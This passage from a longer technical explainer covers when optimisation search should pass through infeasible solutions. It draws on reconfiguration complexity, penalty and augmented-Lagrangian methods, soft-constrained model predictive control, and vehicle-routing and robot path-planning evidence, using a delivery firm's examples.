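Following the falling violation can also lead the search to a feasible plan that is worse than the one it left. Suppose the contract pays only £3,000. Doing nothing is now the best plan, but the rule still selects signing first, because +£3,000 beats every other move. It then selects hiring all four drivers, one at a time, because each costs less than cancelling. The resulting plan is feasible but loses £1,000 a week, and the search then loops between letting one driver go and rehiring one. If the planner saved "do nothing" as its best feasible solution, the excursion does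 no great harm, but the search gains nothing from it.

### Ways out that don't break the constraint

Glover and Hao try several alternatives to breaking constraints, and reject all of them. This responds to the possible objection that better moves would solve the planner's difficulty in the £5,000 problem without breaking any constraints.

Random restarts are the obvious alternative to allowing violations. With five variables there are 17 feasible plans, and a planner that always takes the best improving move reaches the best plan from two of them: that plan itself, and the plan with four drivers and no contract. Restarts are workable at this size, but the number of feasible plans roughly doubles with each extra variable, while the number of good starting points stays at two. With 30 variables, about one start in 268 million leads to the best plan.

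The planner could also refuse to undo recent moves, which is the basic idea of *tabu search*. It would then have to keep hiring at a loss until all the drivers were in place. But the ban would have to cover each of the last *n* − 1 moves, and Glover and Hao object that such a rigid ban leaves too few available moves to work well on most other problems.

Larger moves, which solved the bakery example, don't help much here. The planner would have to flip all *n* variables at once to improve on "do nothing". With 100 variables, there are already about four million ways to flip up to four of them, and none of those is an improvement.

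Another option is to let the variables take fractional values for a while and solve the easier problem that results, known as the *linear programming relaxation*. (This too breaks a constraint temporarily, namely the one that says the firm can't sign half a contract.) It goes straight to the best plan in the original problem. Glover and Hao then rewrite the constraint in a way that leaves the same whole-number plans feasible:

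$$x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \ge 6x_1 - 2.$$

The relaxation's solution is now to sign a third of the contract and hire nobody, for an apparent profit of £1,667. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives "do nothing" again. The oscillation rule behaves as before, because each whole-number plan's violation hasn't changed.

Glover and Hao admit that the example is "cooked". It shows that feasible search can fail badly on a one-line problem and that the obvious repairs are fragile, but it can't show how often real routing or staffing problems look like this. Someone who knew about the contract in advance could also remove the difficulty by adding a single move, "sign and hire everyone". Oscillation didn't need that knowledge, which is the better argument for it.

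### When feasible solutions are cut off from each other

Sometimes no feasible path leads to the best solution, so a planner that stays feasible can't reach it, however long it searches or however much memory it has. In the bakery example, both vans have to carry exactly 1,000 kg. There are four ways to arrange that, and moving any one customer breaks the limit, so a planner that moves one customer at a time can't get from one arrangement to another while staying feasible.

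Whether solutions are islands depends on the moves. Glover and Hao consider an alternative move that flips every variable from some position to the end of the list, which takes the planner from "do nothing" to the best plan in one move. They then add a sixth variable, which can stand for a trainee who costs £1,000 and ties up one of the drivers. The best plan leaves the trainee out. It has six neighbours under the same moves, and all six are infeasible, so the plan is an island.

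Glover and Hao report a 2007 result by Glover about bounded integer programs, which are problems with linear constraints whose variables take whole-number values within fixed ranges. If each move changes one variable by one unit, the infeasible region is always *connected*, meaning the planner can get from any infeasible candidate to any other without passing through a feasible one. The feasible region may not be connected.

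They also apply the result to flips of 0-1 variables, where it holds if out-of-range values such as −1 and 2 count as infeasible candidates, but can fail otherwise. Suppose exactly one of two vans must stay behind as a spare. Sending both and sending neither are both infeasible, but any single flip from either plan produces a feasible one. The planner could get from one to the other through infeasible candidates alone only by considering plans that send −1 or 2 copies of the same van.

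A planner that may use feasible and infeasible candidates freely can get between any two settings of *n* switches in at most *n* flips. For most planners this hardly matters, because the harder part is choosing which switches to flip, and connectedness doesn't help with that.

### Moving between two solutions without breaking anything

Suppose the firm already has two feasible solutions and only wants to know whether a feasible path joins them. Computer scientists call this a *reconfiguration problem*. Hirahara and Ohsaka (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Inapproximability of Ek-SAT Reconfiguration*, give a small example with four variables and six constraints. In the firm's terms, four depots are switching to new booking software one at a time, and some combinations don't work together.

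| If these depots have switched | This depot must have switched too |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 |

The rules allow the firm to have all four depots on the old software or all four on the new, and they allow any one depot to switch first. But on the way from none to four, the firm must at some point have exactly two depots on the new software. The table lists all six possible pairs, and each breaks one rule, so no order of switching satisfies the rules throughout.

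Each of these rules is a *clause*, a statement that at least one of several conditions holds. The top row, for example, means "depot 1 hasn't switched, or depot 2 hasn't, or depot 3 has". A problem made up of clauses with three conditions each is an instance of 3-SAT. *3-SAT reconfiguration* is the problem of deciding whether one given solution can be turned into another by changing one variable at a time, with every clause satisfied after each change.

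Gopalan, Kolaitis, Maneva and Papadimitriou proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A short feasible path would be such a proof, so if they are right, some 3-SAT problems have a feasible path but no short one. Gopalan and colleagues also showed directly that the shortest path can be exponentially long.

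The difficulty of finding a solution doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to move between solutions. *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (Hirahara and Ohsaka, 2024) mentions mismatches in both directions. Colouring a map-like network with three colours is hard, but deciding whether one colouring can turn into another is easy. Finding a shortest path in a network is easy, but deciding whether one shortest path can turn into another through shortest paths only is PSPACE-complete.

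This rules out a general, efficient way for a planner to test whether feasible moves can reach the best solution. The test would be hard even if the planner already had the best solution, which it doesn't.

### The least violation that a path needs

If every path breaks something, the firm may at least want the path that breaks least. The usual version of this problem scores a path by its worst moment:

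$$\text{score of a path} = \min_t \ \frac{\text{constraints satisfied at step } t}{\text{all constraints}},$$

and looks for the path with the highest score. In the depot example, switching in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 breaks one rule after the second switch and none at any other time, so it scores 5/6. Switching in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 breaks one rule after the second switch and two after the third, so it scores 4/6. No path can do better than 5/6.

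This score ignores how long a violation lasts, so a firm that cares about duration would need one of the time-based measures as well.

An approximate answer could be useful if it were easier to find than an exact one. In *Gap Preserving Reductions Between Reconfiguration Problems*, Ohsaka (2023) suggested that a path on which every step violated at most 1% of the clauses might well be good enough. At the time, researchers had shown only that approximation was NP-hard. Ohsaka hypothesized that it was PSPACE-hard and worked out what would follow.

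Hirahara and Ohsaka proved the hypothesis in 2024. They showed that, for some fixed fraction of the constraints, it is PSPACE-hard to distinguish cases where some path breaks no constraints from cases where every path breaks at least that fraction at some step. Their proof did not give a useful value for the fraction, and later work has studied how large it can be.

Their 2025 paper deals with clauses of exactly *k* conditions. On the positive side, an efficient algorithm always finds a path of reasonable length on which every step satisfies at least

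$$1 - \frac{1}{k-1} - \frac{1}{k}$$

of the clauses. The idea behind it is to go through a random assignment. The algorithm changes variables one by one, in random order, until they match the random assignment, and then changes them in random order again until they match the destination. (A standard technique then removes the randomness.) For *k* = 10 the formula guarantees 79%, and a closer analysis gives 81%.

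Hirahara and Ohsaka showed that for large enough *k* it is PSPACE-hard to distinguish problems that have a path breaking no clauses from problems where every path breaks more than 1/(10*k*) of the clauses at some step. They found this surprising, and it is, because a random assignment breaks only one clause in 2<sup>*k*</sup> on average, far below that threshold when *k* is large. Nearly every assignment is therefore acceptable, but it can still be hard to get from the start to the goal through acceptable ones. Even if a firm finds that almost all random plans satisfy nearly all of its constraints, its planner may not be able to move freely between them.

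The latest result, from July 2026, covers constraints of any form, each of which involves *q* variables with possibly many values. Hirahara and Ohsaka (2026), in *Optimal PSPACE-hardness of Approximating q-CSP Reconfiguration*, place the threshold at

$$\frac{1}{2^{q-1}}.$$

When each constraint links two variables, the threshold is one half. It is PSPACE-hard to distinguish problems that have a path breaking no constraints from problems where every path breaks nearly half of them at some step. The previous best threshold for two variables was 0.9, or breaking about a tenth of the constraints. The problem becomes easy when the threshold is just below one half.

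The same paper contains a result that supports temporary violation. If a path exists that satisfies every constraint at every step, even an exponentially long one, then a path of polynomial length also exists on which every step satisfies close to a 1/2<sup>*q*−1</sup> share of the constraints, where *q* is the number of variables in each constraint. Breaking constraints on the way can therefore save exponentially many steps, but with two-variable constraints the shorter path may break about half of them at some step.

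These are worst-case results, and a particular firm's problem may be much easier. They also matter more for violations that are executed, such as those at the four depots, where it is worth a great deal of effort to find the path that violates the constraints least. When the route plans exist only in memory, a planner can break half the constraints in moving from one plan to another, or load the second plan from a file, but it first has to find that second plan.

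### Getting back

In some problems, a search that has broken a constraint can easily become feasible again. *Runtime Analysis of RLS and the (1+1) EA for the Chance-constrained Knapsack* (2021) studies a loading problem with uncertain item weights, where the probability of an overload must stay below a limit. Starting from any selection of the *n* items, simple local search reaches a feasible one in an expected time of order *n* log *n*, and a method that may change several items at once does so in at most order *n*² log *n*. Every item has the same expected weight, so while the load is too heavy, the search only has to remove items, and removing any of them helps.

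Violations are harder to repair in routing, because every parcel has to go on some van. Moving a parcel off an overloaded van adds weight to another, which may push that van over its limit. The contract problem has a milder version of this difficulty, since one of the moves that reduced the violation led straight back to the start.

In the worst case, a search that leaves the feasible region never returns to it. *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) considers random changes that never turn an infeasible candidate into a feasible one. With such changes, if all the early candidates are infeasible, all later ones are too. If there is any chance of this happening, the expected time to find even a local optimum has no upper bound. A planner can avoid this by starting from a known feasible solution and keeping it, or by using a repair procedure that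 works.

A search that has difficulty returning to feasibility can also waste effort. Lukasiewycz, Glaß and colleagues (2008) observe that straightforward local-search moves tend to produce infeasible solutions in discrete constrained problems, and that the search then converges poorly, so they designed a new local-search operator for such problems. For some planners, then, the problem is too many infeasible candidates, and giving the planner more freedom to keep them would make little sense.

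### Evidence from evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms keep one or more candidates, change them at random, and retain the better ones. Much of the theory on this question comes from studying these algorithms, because a designer can easily allow or forbid infeasible candidates.

Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, derived a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for infeasible solutions to help the search. If a problem meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, neither condition determines whether infeasible solutions will help. They also proved that using infeasible solutions can make a hard problem easy for an evolutionary algorithm.

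The contract problem shows how large such a change can be. Take *n* = 10, so that a contract worth £10,000 needs nine drivers, and let the algorithm flip each variable with a probability of one in ten at each attempt. If it starts from "do nothing" and rejects infeasible or worse plans, it can only succeed by flipping all ten variables at once. That takes ten billion attempts on average. Now let it keep infeasible plans but subtract £1,050 for each missing driver. Signing the contract improves the score, and so does each hire after that, and the expected number of attempts is below 90. (The amount has to lie between £1,000 and about £1,111. Below that range, the algorithm signs the contract and hires nobody. Above it, signing alone no longer improves the score.)

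Yu and Zhou used two simple test problems to argue that keeping infeasible solutions could help or hinder the search, depending on how the scores were laid out. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) reanalysed these problems with experiments and further mathematics. In While and Hingston's interpretation, the important effect is on the probability of finding the best solution at all, not on how running time grows with problem size.

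The share of runs that succeed, together with how much computation each run takes, gives a firm a fairer picture of a planner than its average running time. Suppose that a feasible-only planner finds the best routes within 100 steps in 2% of its runs and gets permanently stuck in the other 98%. Its average running time over all runs is infinite, even though someone who stops each run after 100 steps and starts again will need only about 50 runs, or 5,000 steps, which may take a second. Averaging over only the successful runs gives a figure of at most 100 steps, but leaves out the 98% of runs that failed.

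Restarts aren't enough for every problem. In the contract problem with 30 variables, the success rate per start was one in 268 million. At that rate, it makes little difference whether we call the failure a low chance of success or exponential running time.

While and Hingston also tested a *multi-objective* approach, which treats constraint handling as a separate objective instead of including it in a single score. After adding one test problem, they report that it did better than the earlier single-objective methods. This is promising, but three small test problems are too few to show that the approach is better in general. *Analysis of Solution Quality of a Multiobjective Optimization-based Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) describes a loading problem where a method of this type still fails. The population fills up with copies of a local optimum and of one infeasible solution. To make progress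 from either, the algorithm has to change many variables at once, and the number grows with the size of the problem. If it had to change ten particular variables out of 100, each with a probability of 1%, the odds would be about one in 10<sup>20</sup> per attempt. The algorithm had infeasible candidates available throughout, but none of them helped it reach a better solution.

On other problems, staying feasible hardly holds the search back. *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* (2020) covers the task of choosing at least *B* items out of *n* at the lowest total cost. A simple local search may start from an infeasible selection, but it never leaves the feasible region once it gets there, and it still finds the optimum in an expected time of order *n*². Suppose the firm has to pick at least *B* drivers from a list with different wages. Whenever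 a feasible selection isn't the cheapest possible, the search can drop a driver it doesn't need or replace an expensive one with a cheaper one. The new selection is feasible too, so the search doesn't get stuck.

A feasible-only search may even have better guarantees. *Maximizing Submodular or Monotone Functions under Partition Matroid Constraints* (2020) studies the problem of choosing a limited number of items from each of several groups. It bounds the time an evolutionary algorithm needs to find a solution of a certain quality, and suggests that admitting only feasible solutions would probably improve such worst-case bounds. However, the algorithm would then lose the chance to improve infeasible solutions that are very close to excellent feasible ones, and might be worse at escaping local optima. A firm that needs a guarantee on every run may therefore prefer to stay feasible, but allowing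 infeasible solutions may be better if it can run the search many times and keep the best result.

### Signs to look for in practice

Since no efficient test settles the question in general, the firm has to look at how its own planner behaves. An easy place to start is with the moves the planner rejects. Glover and Hao suggest recording moves that often looked attractive but that the search never made, including those excluded by a screening rule. Signing the contract is one such move. If the record shows the planner repeatedly rejecting the same few overloads, each of which would save 20 km, the weight limit may well be holding the search back. If the rejected moves would hardly have shortened the routes, the planner is stuck for some other reason. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the £3,000 contract also looked attractive but didn't lead to a better plan.

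The firm should also try a larger feasible move before it allows violations. If that gets the planner unstuck, the firm doesn't need a way to penalize or repair overloads.

Once the planner does cross the constraint boundary, where its excursions end shows whether they are useful. Useful excursions end at new feasible solutions, some of them better than the old ones. If nearly all excursions end at the solution they started from, the planner is undoing its own moves. If most never return to feasibility, the planner has no working way to restore it.

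The bare number of infeasible candidates says less than one might expect. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) looks at candidates with at least one variable outside its permitted range. If each of *n* variables independently has a probability *p* of being out of range, the probability that the candidate is infeasible is

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which comes to 63% for a hundred variables with a 1% chance each. A planner can thus spend most of its time on infeasible candidates simply because its problem is large. The same paper cites an experiment in which highly competitive versions of *differential evolution*, a search method for continuous variables, generated up to 93% infeasible points on the harder test functions. Its conclusion is that whether a good algorithm should generate so many remains an open question.

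It also points out a more basic obstacle: in the vast majority of real applications, nobody can evaluate a candidate whose variables are out of range. A planner can calculate the length of a route with 1,400 kg on board, but a route that sends out −1 vans has no length. The planner gets no guidance from candidates it can't score, so the firm should correct or discard them immediately, whatever it decides about overloads.

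If the signs are mixed, the firm can run a trial on a few dozen past days. The trial compares three planners: one that stays feasible and restarts when stuck, one that stays feasible but has larger moves, and one that may pass through overloads. Each gets the same computing time, including time spent on repairs and restarts, and the firm counts how often each ends with feasible routes below a target length. The planner with larger moves is an important control because, without it, the firm might credit the overloads with an improvement that an ordinary exchange of customers would have produced.

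## Pricing violations and returning to a feasible plan

A planner that allows overloaded routes needs a way to compare them with legal ones. It can add a penalty to the total distance for each unit of violation. Suppose one set of routes is 6 km shorter than another but overloads a van by 400 kg. A penalty of 0.01 km per excess kilogram adds 4 km, so the overloaded routes still score better. If the penalty is 0.02 km per kilogram, it adds 8 km and the legal routes score better. The size of the penalty affects how far the search goes past the load limit and whether it returns to legal routes.

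### Two shapes of penalty

A problem with one variable shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose the cooling unit in a chilled van runs at power *x*, burns *x*² pounds' worth of fuel an hour, and keeps the food cold only if *x* is at least 1:

$$\text{minimise } x^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 1.$$

The answer is *x* = 1. Now remove the constraint and charge for the shortfall instead. With a *quadratic penalty* of weight μ, the total cost for any *x* below 1 is

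$$x^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}(1-x)^2.$$

Setting the derivative, $2x - \mu(1-x)$, to zero gives $x = \mu/(2+\mu)$. This approaches 1 as μ grows but stays below 1 for every finite μ. The quadratic penalty is almost flat near the limit, while each extra unit of power still costs about £2 in fuel, so stopping slightly short always lowers the total cost.

An *absolute penalty* charges in proportion to the shortfall:

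$$x^2 + \rho \max(0,\, 1-x).$$

Below $x = 1$, the derivative of the cost is $2x - \rho$. If $\rho$ is 1, the minimum is at $x = 0.5$ and the food gets warm. If $\rho$ is 2 or more, the cost falls until $x = 1$ and rises after it, so the minimum is at 1.

| Weight (μ or ρ) | *x* with the quadratic penalty | *x* with the absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1 |
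| 100 | 0.98 | 1 |

The threshold of 2 is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost rises as the constraint tightens. If the food needed a power of 1.01 instead of 1, the fuel would cost about £1.02 instead of £1, a rate of about £2 per unit of power. If violations are priced below this rate, breaking the constraint slightly is cheaper than obeying it.

The same result holds for many constraints. Write them as $g_i(x) \le 0$, with multipliers $\lambda_i$, and suppose that the problem is *convex*, which means roughly that the objective is bowl-shaped and the feasible set has no dents or gaps. Let $x^*$ be the best feasible solution. If ρ is at least as large as every multiplier, then for any *x*,

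$$f(x^*) \;\le\; f(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(x) \;\le\; f(x) + \rho \sum_i \max(0, g_i(x)).$$

The left inequality is the defining property of the multipliers $\lambda_i$, and the right one holds because each $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and ρ. So no infeasible candidate can score better than $x^*$, and none can tie with it if ρ is strictly larger than every multiplier. A penalty with this property is called *exact*. For non-convex problems, a weaker version of the result holds only near a well-behaved local optimum, so an optimiser can still settle somewhere else.

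The absolute penalty has a sharp corner at the limit. With ρ = 100, the slope jumps from −98 just below *x* = 1 to 2 just above it, and an optimiser that takes steps in proportion to the slope will bounce from one side to the other. A *slack variable* removes the corner. It stands for the shortfall, and the optimiser chooses it together with *x*:

$$\text{minimise } x^2 + \rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + s \ge 1, \quad s \ge 0.$$

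This has the same answer as before, at the cost of one more variable.

### Working out the price from the shortfall

The firm rarely knows the multipliers in advance, but it can estimate them from the violation that remains after each attempt. This is the idea behind the *augmented Lagrangian* method, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed independently in 1969. It keeps a running estimate $\lambda_i$ of each multiplier and alternates between two steps. It first minimises

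$$f(x) + \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_i \max\left(0,\; g_i(x) + \frac{\lambda_i}{\mu}\right)^2$$

with the estimates held fixed. It then updates each estimate using the new *x*:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i + \mu\, g_i(x)\right).$$

A constraint's multiplier λ rises if the solution still breaks the constraint and falls, though never below zero, if the solution satisfies it with room to spare. For the cooling unit, each minimisation gives $x = (\lambda + \mu)/(2 + \mu)$. With μ fixed at 10 and λ starting at 0, the rounds go as follows.

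| Round | λ at the start | *x* | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 1.944 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1.991 | 0.9992 | 0.0008 |

The estimate approaches 2 and the shortfall shrinks by a factor of six each time. A plain quadratic penalty would need μ to be about 2,590 to get as close as round 4, and weights of that size make the minimisation itself harder. (Learning systems can adjust a multiplier in much the same way.)

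All four answers are still slightly infeasible. If even a tiny shortfall matters, the firm can set a target slightly above what it needs. With a target power of 1.001 instead of 1, the fourth round gives 1.0002, which satisfies the real constraint.

### Controllers that plan again at every step

The cooling problem always has a feasible solution, but a controller on a real van may reach a state from which no feasible plan exists, and it must still act.

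In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller measures the current state, plans a sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and then measures and plans again. Suppose it has to keep chilled food at or below 5°C, and the cooling unit can lower the temperature by at most 0.4°C a minute. After a long delivery with the doors open, the food is at 6°C. The unit can cool it only to 5.6°C in the next minute, so every plan breaks the limit. If the limit is a hard constraint, the planning problem has no solution, and the controller has no power setting to apply.

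With slack, the controller requires the temperature at minute *t* to be at most $5 + s_t$ and is penalized for each $s_t$. Full power brings the food to 5.6, 5.2 and 4.8°C, with slacks of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The problem now has a solution from any starting temperature. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) proves this property for a controller that uses recorded data instead of a model. Its relaxed problem has a solution whatever the latest measurements are, so it will also have one at every later step.

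The exactness result carries over to such controllers, and work on penalties in MPC commonly cites Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), for example, gives a racing car's controller a slack variable for the edge of the track, with a linear penalty above a threshold. If the penalty is high enough, the controller chooses a plan that crosses the edge only when every available plan does.

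Exactness applies only when a feasible plan exists. Once the food is at 6°C, the price determines how quickly the controller cools it. At full power, the slacks add up to 0.8 degree-minutes. At half power, the food cools by 0.2°C a minute and the slacks add up to 2.0. If half power saves 6p of fuel over the same period, the controller will use it whenever the price is below 5p per degree-minute. The food then stays too warm for longer than necessary, and this violation is executed because the controller's plans run real equipment.

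Some constraints should stay hard rather than get a slack variable. *BP-MPC* (2023) softens the constraints on the state but keeps those on the inputs hard, because a controller can always choose a permitted input. For example, it can always choose a power setting that the unit supports, even though it can't choose the temperature after a door has been open. A plan that ran the unit at 120% of its maximum power would be useless. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) adds an explicit hard constraint on the first input, the only one the controller is about to apply.

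Slack also keeps a controller running without making it safe. Many controllers include a *terminal constraint*, which requires each plan to end in a set of states from which the system can stay within its limits. For a van approaching a junction, the set might contain every combination of speed and distance at which the van can still brake in time. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes a common practice of relaxing this constraint with a heavily penalised slack variable when it can't be met. This gives the controller an action to take, and the constraint may become satisfiable again, but the state may also leave the set and a real violation may follow. This is a reasonable way to recover when food is one degree too warm. For the van at the junction, the firm needs a separate emergency action, such as braking as hard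 as possible.

A very large penalty for violating constraints can cause problems, and the controller's design matters as well as the penalty's size. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term, the part of the penalty that makes it exact, may do harm, although too small a term can lose exactness. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) finds that in existing soft-constrained designs, a large quadratic penalty can worsen stability, meaning the controller's ability to bring the system back to its target and hold it there. It proposes a design that avoids this. *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* also offers a design with a stability guarantee. That design works from a much larger set of starting states than hard constraints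 allow, and it behaves like the original controller whenever that controller can meet all the constraints.

### Prices that follow the search

A route planner can set its penalties more freely, since nobody drives the candidate routes. But no single penalty suits every day. An extra kilogram of capacity would save many kilometres in the week before Christmas, when the vans are full, but none in January, when they are half empty.

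Vidal's routing program, the hybrid genetic search that keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate pools, therefore adjusts the penalty for violations as it runs. It aims for a fixed share of local search results to be feasible, 20% by default. At regular intervals, it counts the feasible solutions and changes the penalty by a small factor to move the share towards the target. For example, it raises the penalty if only 5% are feasible, because the penalty is then too low to prevent enough overloads, and lowers it if 60% are.

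A target of 20% means that four out of five local searches end with an overloaded van. This is deliberate, because Vidal expects the best solutions to lie near the boundary of the feasible set, and a moderate penalty keeps the search close to that boundary on both sides. The step that combines two sets of routes into a new one ignores capacity. It treats each set as one long list of customers and mixes the two lists. A separate algorithm then cuts the result into routes.

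The repair step temporarily multiplies the penalty for violations by ten. At the usual 0.01 km per kilogram, an overload of 400 kg adds a penalty of 4 km and may be worth keeping. During repair the penalty is 40 km, so almost any move that removes the overload is an improvement. The program then returns to the lower penalty for the next candidate.

Each pool grows to 65 solutions before the program cuts it back to 25, removing duplicates first and then the solutions with the worst combined rank for quality and variety. With one shared pool, a penalty set too low could fill it with overloaded routes, and one set too high could remove them all. Separate pools prevent both problems while the program adjusts the penalty.

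*Neural Networks for Local Search and Crossover in Vehicle Routing* (Santana, Lodi and Vidal, 2022) reports that four of the five best programs in a 2022 routing challenge were built on this method. The paper's version attempts a repair after every infeasible result, while Vidal's does so half the time. We can't tell from the ranking how much allowing overloads contributed, because those programs also had good moves, fast code and careful control of variety.

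### What lateness should cost

Vidal, Crainic and colleagues (2013), in *Time-Window Relaxations in Vehicle Routing Heuristics*, did isolate the effect of allowing violations, for routes with delivery windows. They ran the same search methods with and without late deliveries, and compared four ways to price lateness:

- *Late arrival*: the van may arrive after a window closes, and pays for each minute.
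- *Early and late arrival*: the van may also serve a customer before the window opens, for a price.
- *Return in time*: this is the "time warp" from earlier, which charges for each minute that a late van turns its clock back.
- *Flexible travel time*: the van may pay to shorten a drive or a delivery, but to no less than half the normal time.

In some of these schemes, lateness at one stop carries over to the next. Suppose a van reaches the clinic twenty minutes late, and the next four customers have such tight windows that it reaches each of them twenty minutes late too. Under late arrival, the route is penalized for 100 minutes. Under return in time, it is penalized for only twenty, because the clock is set back to remove the delay before the van leaves the clinic. Vidal and colleagues suggest that late arrival therefore makes the planner less likely to insert customers near the start of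 a route, even if a small change later would fix the problem.

The schemes also differ in how long a move takes to evaluate. A routing search spends most of its time testing moves, and each move cuts a few routes into pieces and joins them differently. With return in time, the planner stores four numbers for each piece: its duration *D*, its time warp *TW*, and the earliest and latest starting times *E* and *L* that keep both as low as possible. To join piece 1 to piece 2, with a drive of length *d* between them, it computes

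$$TW = TW_1 + TW_2 + \max(0,\; E_1 + D_1 - TW_1 + d - L_2).$$

If piece 1 can start no earlier than 8:00, takes 110 minutes without any warp, and lies 30 minutes from a clinic that needs the van by 10:00, the new time warp is 20 minutes. The planner updates the other three numbers in a similar way. These updates take the same amount of work whether the pieces contain three customers or three hundred, as does the standard test for a planner that allows no lateness. For the two schemes with ordinary late or early arrivals, the fastest known methods take time that grows with the logarithm of the number of customers.

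Vidal and colleagues tested a hybrid genetic search and a simpler iterated local search on 176 standard problems with 100 to 400 customers. For each problem, they calculated the percentage by which the routes were longer than the best found in any of the experiments. The table gives the average of these percentages and the average computing time.

| Treatment of lateness | Genetic search: extra distance | Minutes | Local search: extra distance | Minutes |
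|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never allowed | 0.77% | 17.4 | 2.42% | 10.5 |
| Late arrival | 0.23% | 27.7 | 0.81% | 15.0 |
| Early and late arrival | 0.21% | 460.3 | 0.85% | 262.5 |
| Return in time | 0.22% | 14.0 | 0.80% | 8.1 |
| Flexible travel time | 0.20% | 18.6 | 0.65% | 10.6 |

Allowing lateness removed about two thirds or more of the extra distance, whatever scheme the planner used. The search was also faster with return in time than when it stayed feasible. The very long times for early and late arrival partly reflect a slower evaluation method, which the researchers chose because it was simpler to program. The difference between allowing and forbidding lateness was far too large to be due to chance. Differences between the four schemes were small, and for the genetic search they weren't statistically significant.

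This is good evidence that candidate violations help in routing. The feasible-only planner could already exchange groups of up to two customers between vans, so the gain isn't just due to a poor set of moves. The gain also appeared on other kinds of problem. With a fleet of mixed vehicle types, for example, the genetic search's extra distance fell from 0.79% to about 0.05%. Vidal and colleagues suggest that larger vehicles need longer, more tightly packed routes, and that the intermediate plans between one arrangement and another may include several late deliveries.

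The gain is modest in absolute terms if the planner is already good. At these average rates, a firm that drives 10,000 km a week and plans with the genetic search would save about 57 km a week by moving from the top row to the bottom row. A cruder planner gains more. For a basic local search on the 100-customer problems, allowing lateness cut the extra distance from 3.91% to about 2.6% when the search started from random routes, and from 2.66% to about 2.2% when it started from routes built by a standard construction method. Part of the benefit of allowing violations is therefore that it makes up for a bad start.

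Penalties also make it easier to start planning. Finding any feasible set of routes with delivery windows is NP-hard, so a planner that must start from one may not find it. With penalties, the firm can test whether one fewer van would be enough by removing a van, running the planner, and checking whether it ends with feasible routes. A planner that always keeps its routes feasible needs special procedures for this test.

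### Paths that begin inside an obstacle

A trajectory optimiser treats a robot arm's path as a list of positions and improves it by shifting all of them a little at a time. Suppose the depot's arm has to move a parcel from one side of a pillar to the other. The optimiser can start with a straight line through the pillar and penalise positions inside the pillar, so that reducing the penalty moves the path out.

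*CHOMP* (Ratliff, Zucker and colleagues, 2009) is an influential method of this kind. Its objective adds a cost for jerky motion to a cost for being close to or inside an obstacle. Inside an obstacle, the cost falls as a point moves towards the surface, so the optimiser can follow the slope to move the path out. TrajOpt, which Schulman, Ho and colleagues introduced in *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization* (2013), uses absolute penalties instead. It replaces the true problem with a convex approximation near the current path, solves that, and repeats. If the resulting path still collides, TrajOpt raises the penalty weight and continues.

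The slope isn't always informative. If the straight line goes exactly through the middle of the pillar, left and right are equally good and the penalty may give no sideways push at all. A tiny random shift is enough to fix that, but other traps are stable. Suppose an arm 30 cm wide tries to pass between two crates 20 cm apart. In the middle of the gap, it overlaps each crate by 5 cm. If it moves δ cm to one side, for any δ up to 5, the sum of the squared overlaps is

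$$(5+\delta)^2 + (5-\delta)^2 = 50 + 2\delta^2,$$

which is lowest at δ = 0. The path stays in the gap although there may be plenty of room to go around both crates. This is an *infeasible local minimum*, a candidate that breaks a constraint and from which every small change makes the violation worse. Raising the price doesn't help, because it multiplies the whole expression by the same number and leaves the minimum where it was.

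The optimiser has to start from a different path, such as one that already goes around the crates. Sundaralingam, Hari and colleagues made this practical on a large scale with their planner *cuRobo* (2023), which uses a graphics processor to optimise many paths from different starting points in parallel. If one path gets stuck between the crates, another may start on the open side.

### Robots that collide only in the plan

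With several robots, a planner can also repair collisions directly instead of penalizing them. Suppose robot B has to go through a narrow corridor in the depot, and robot A's destination is the mouth of that corridor. If the planner fixes A's path first, A arrives before B and blocks the corridor, leaving B with no path.

*MAPF-LNS2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by first giving every robot a path, even if some collide. (MAPF stands for multi-agent path finding.) It then repeatedly picks a small group of robots, erases their paths, and replans them one at a time. Each new path is chosen to have as few collisions as possible, then to be as short as possible. The planner keeps the new paths if the number of colliding pairs hasn't gone up, and stops when no collisions remain. In the corridor, it lets B's first path run through A, which makes one colliding pair. When it later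 replans both robots with B first, A waits until B has passed, which removes the collision.

Here the planner measures progress by the number of colliding pairs, much as progress in the contract problem was measured by the number of missing drivers. Fewer collisions always take priority over shorter paths, so no penalty weight has to be set. The method can still get stuck if every group it tries leaves the same collisions in place.

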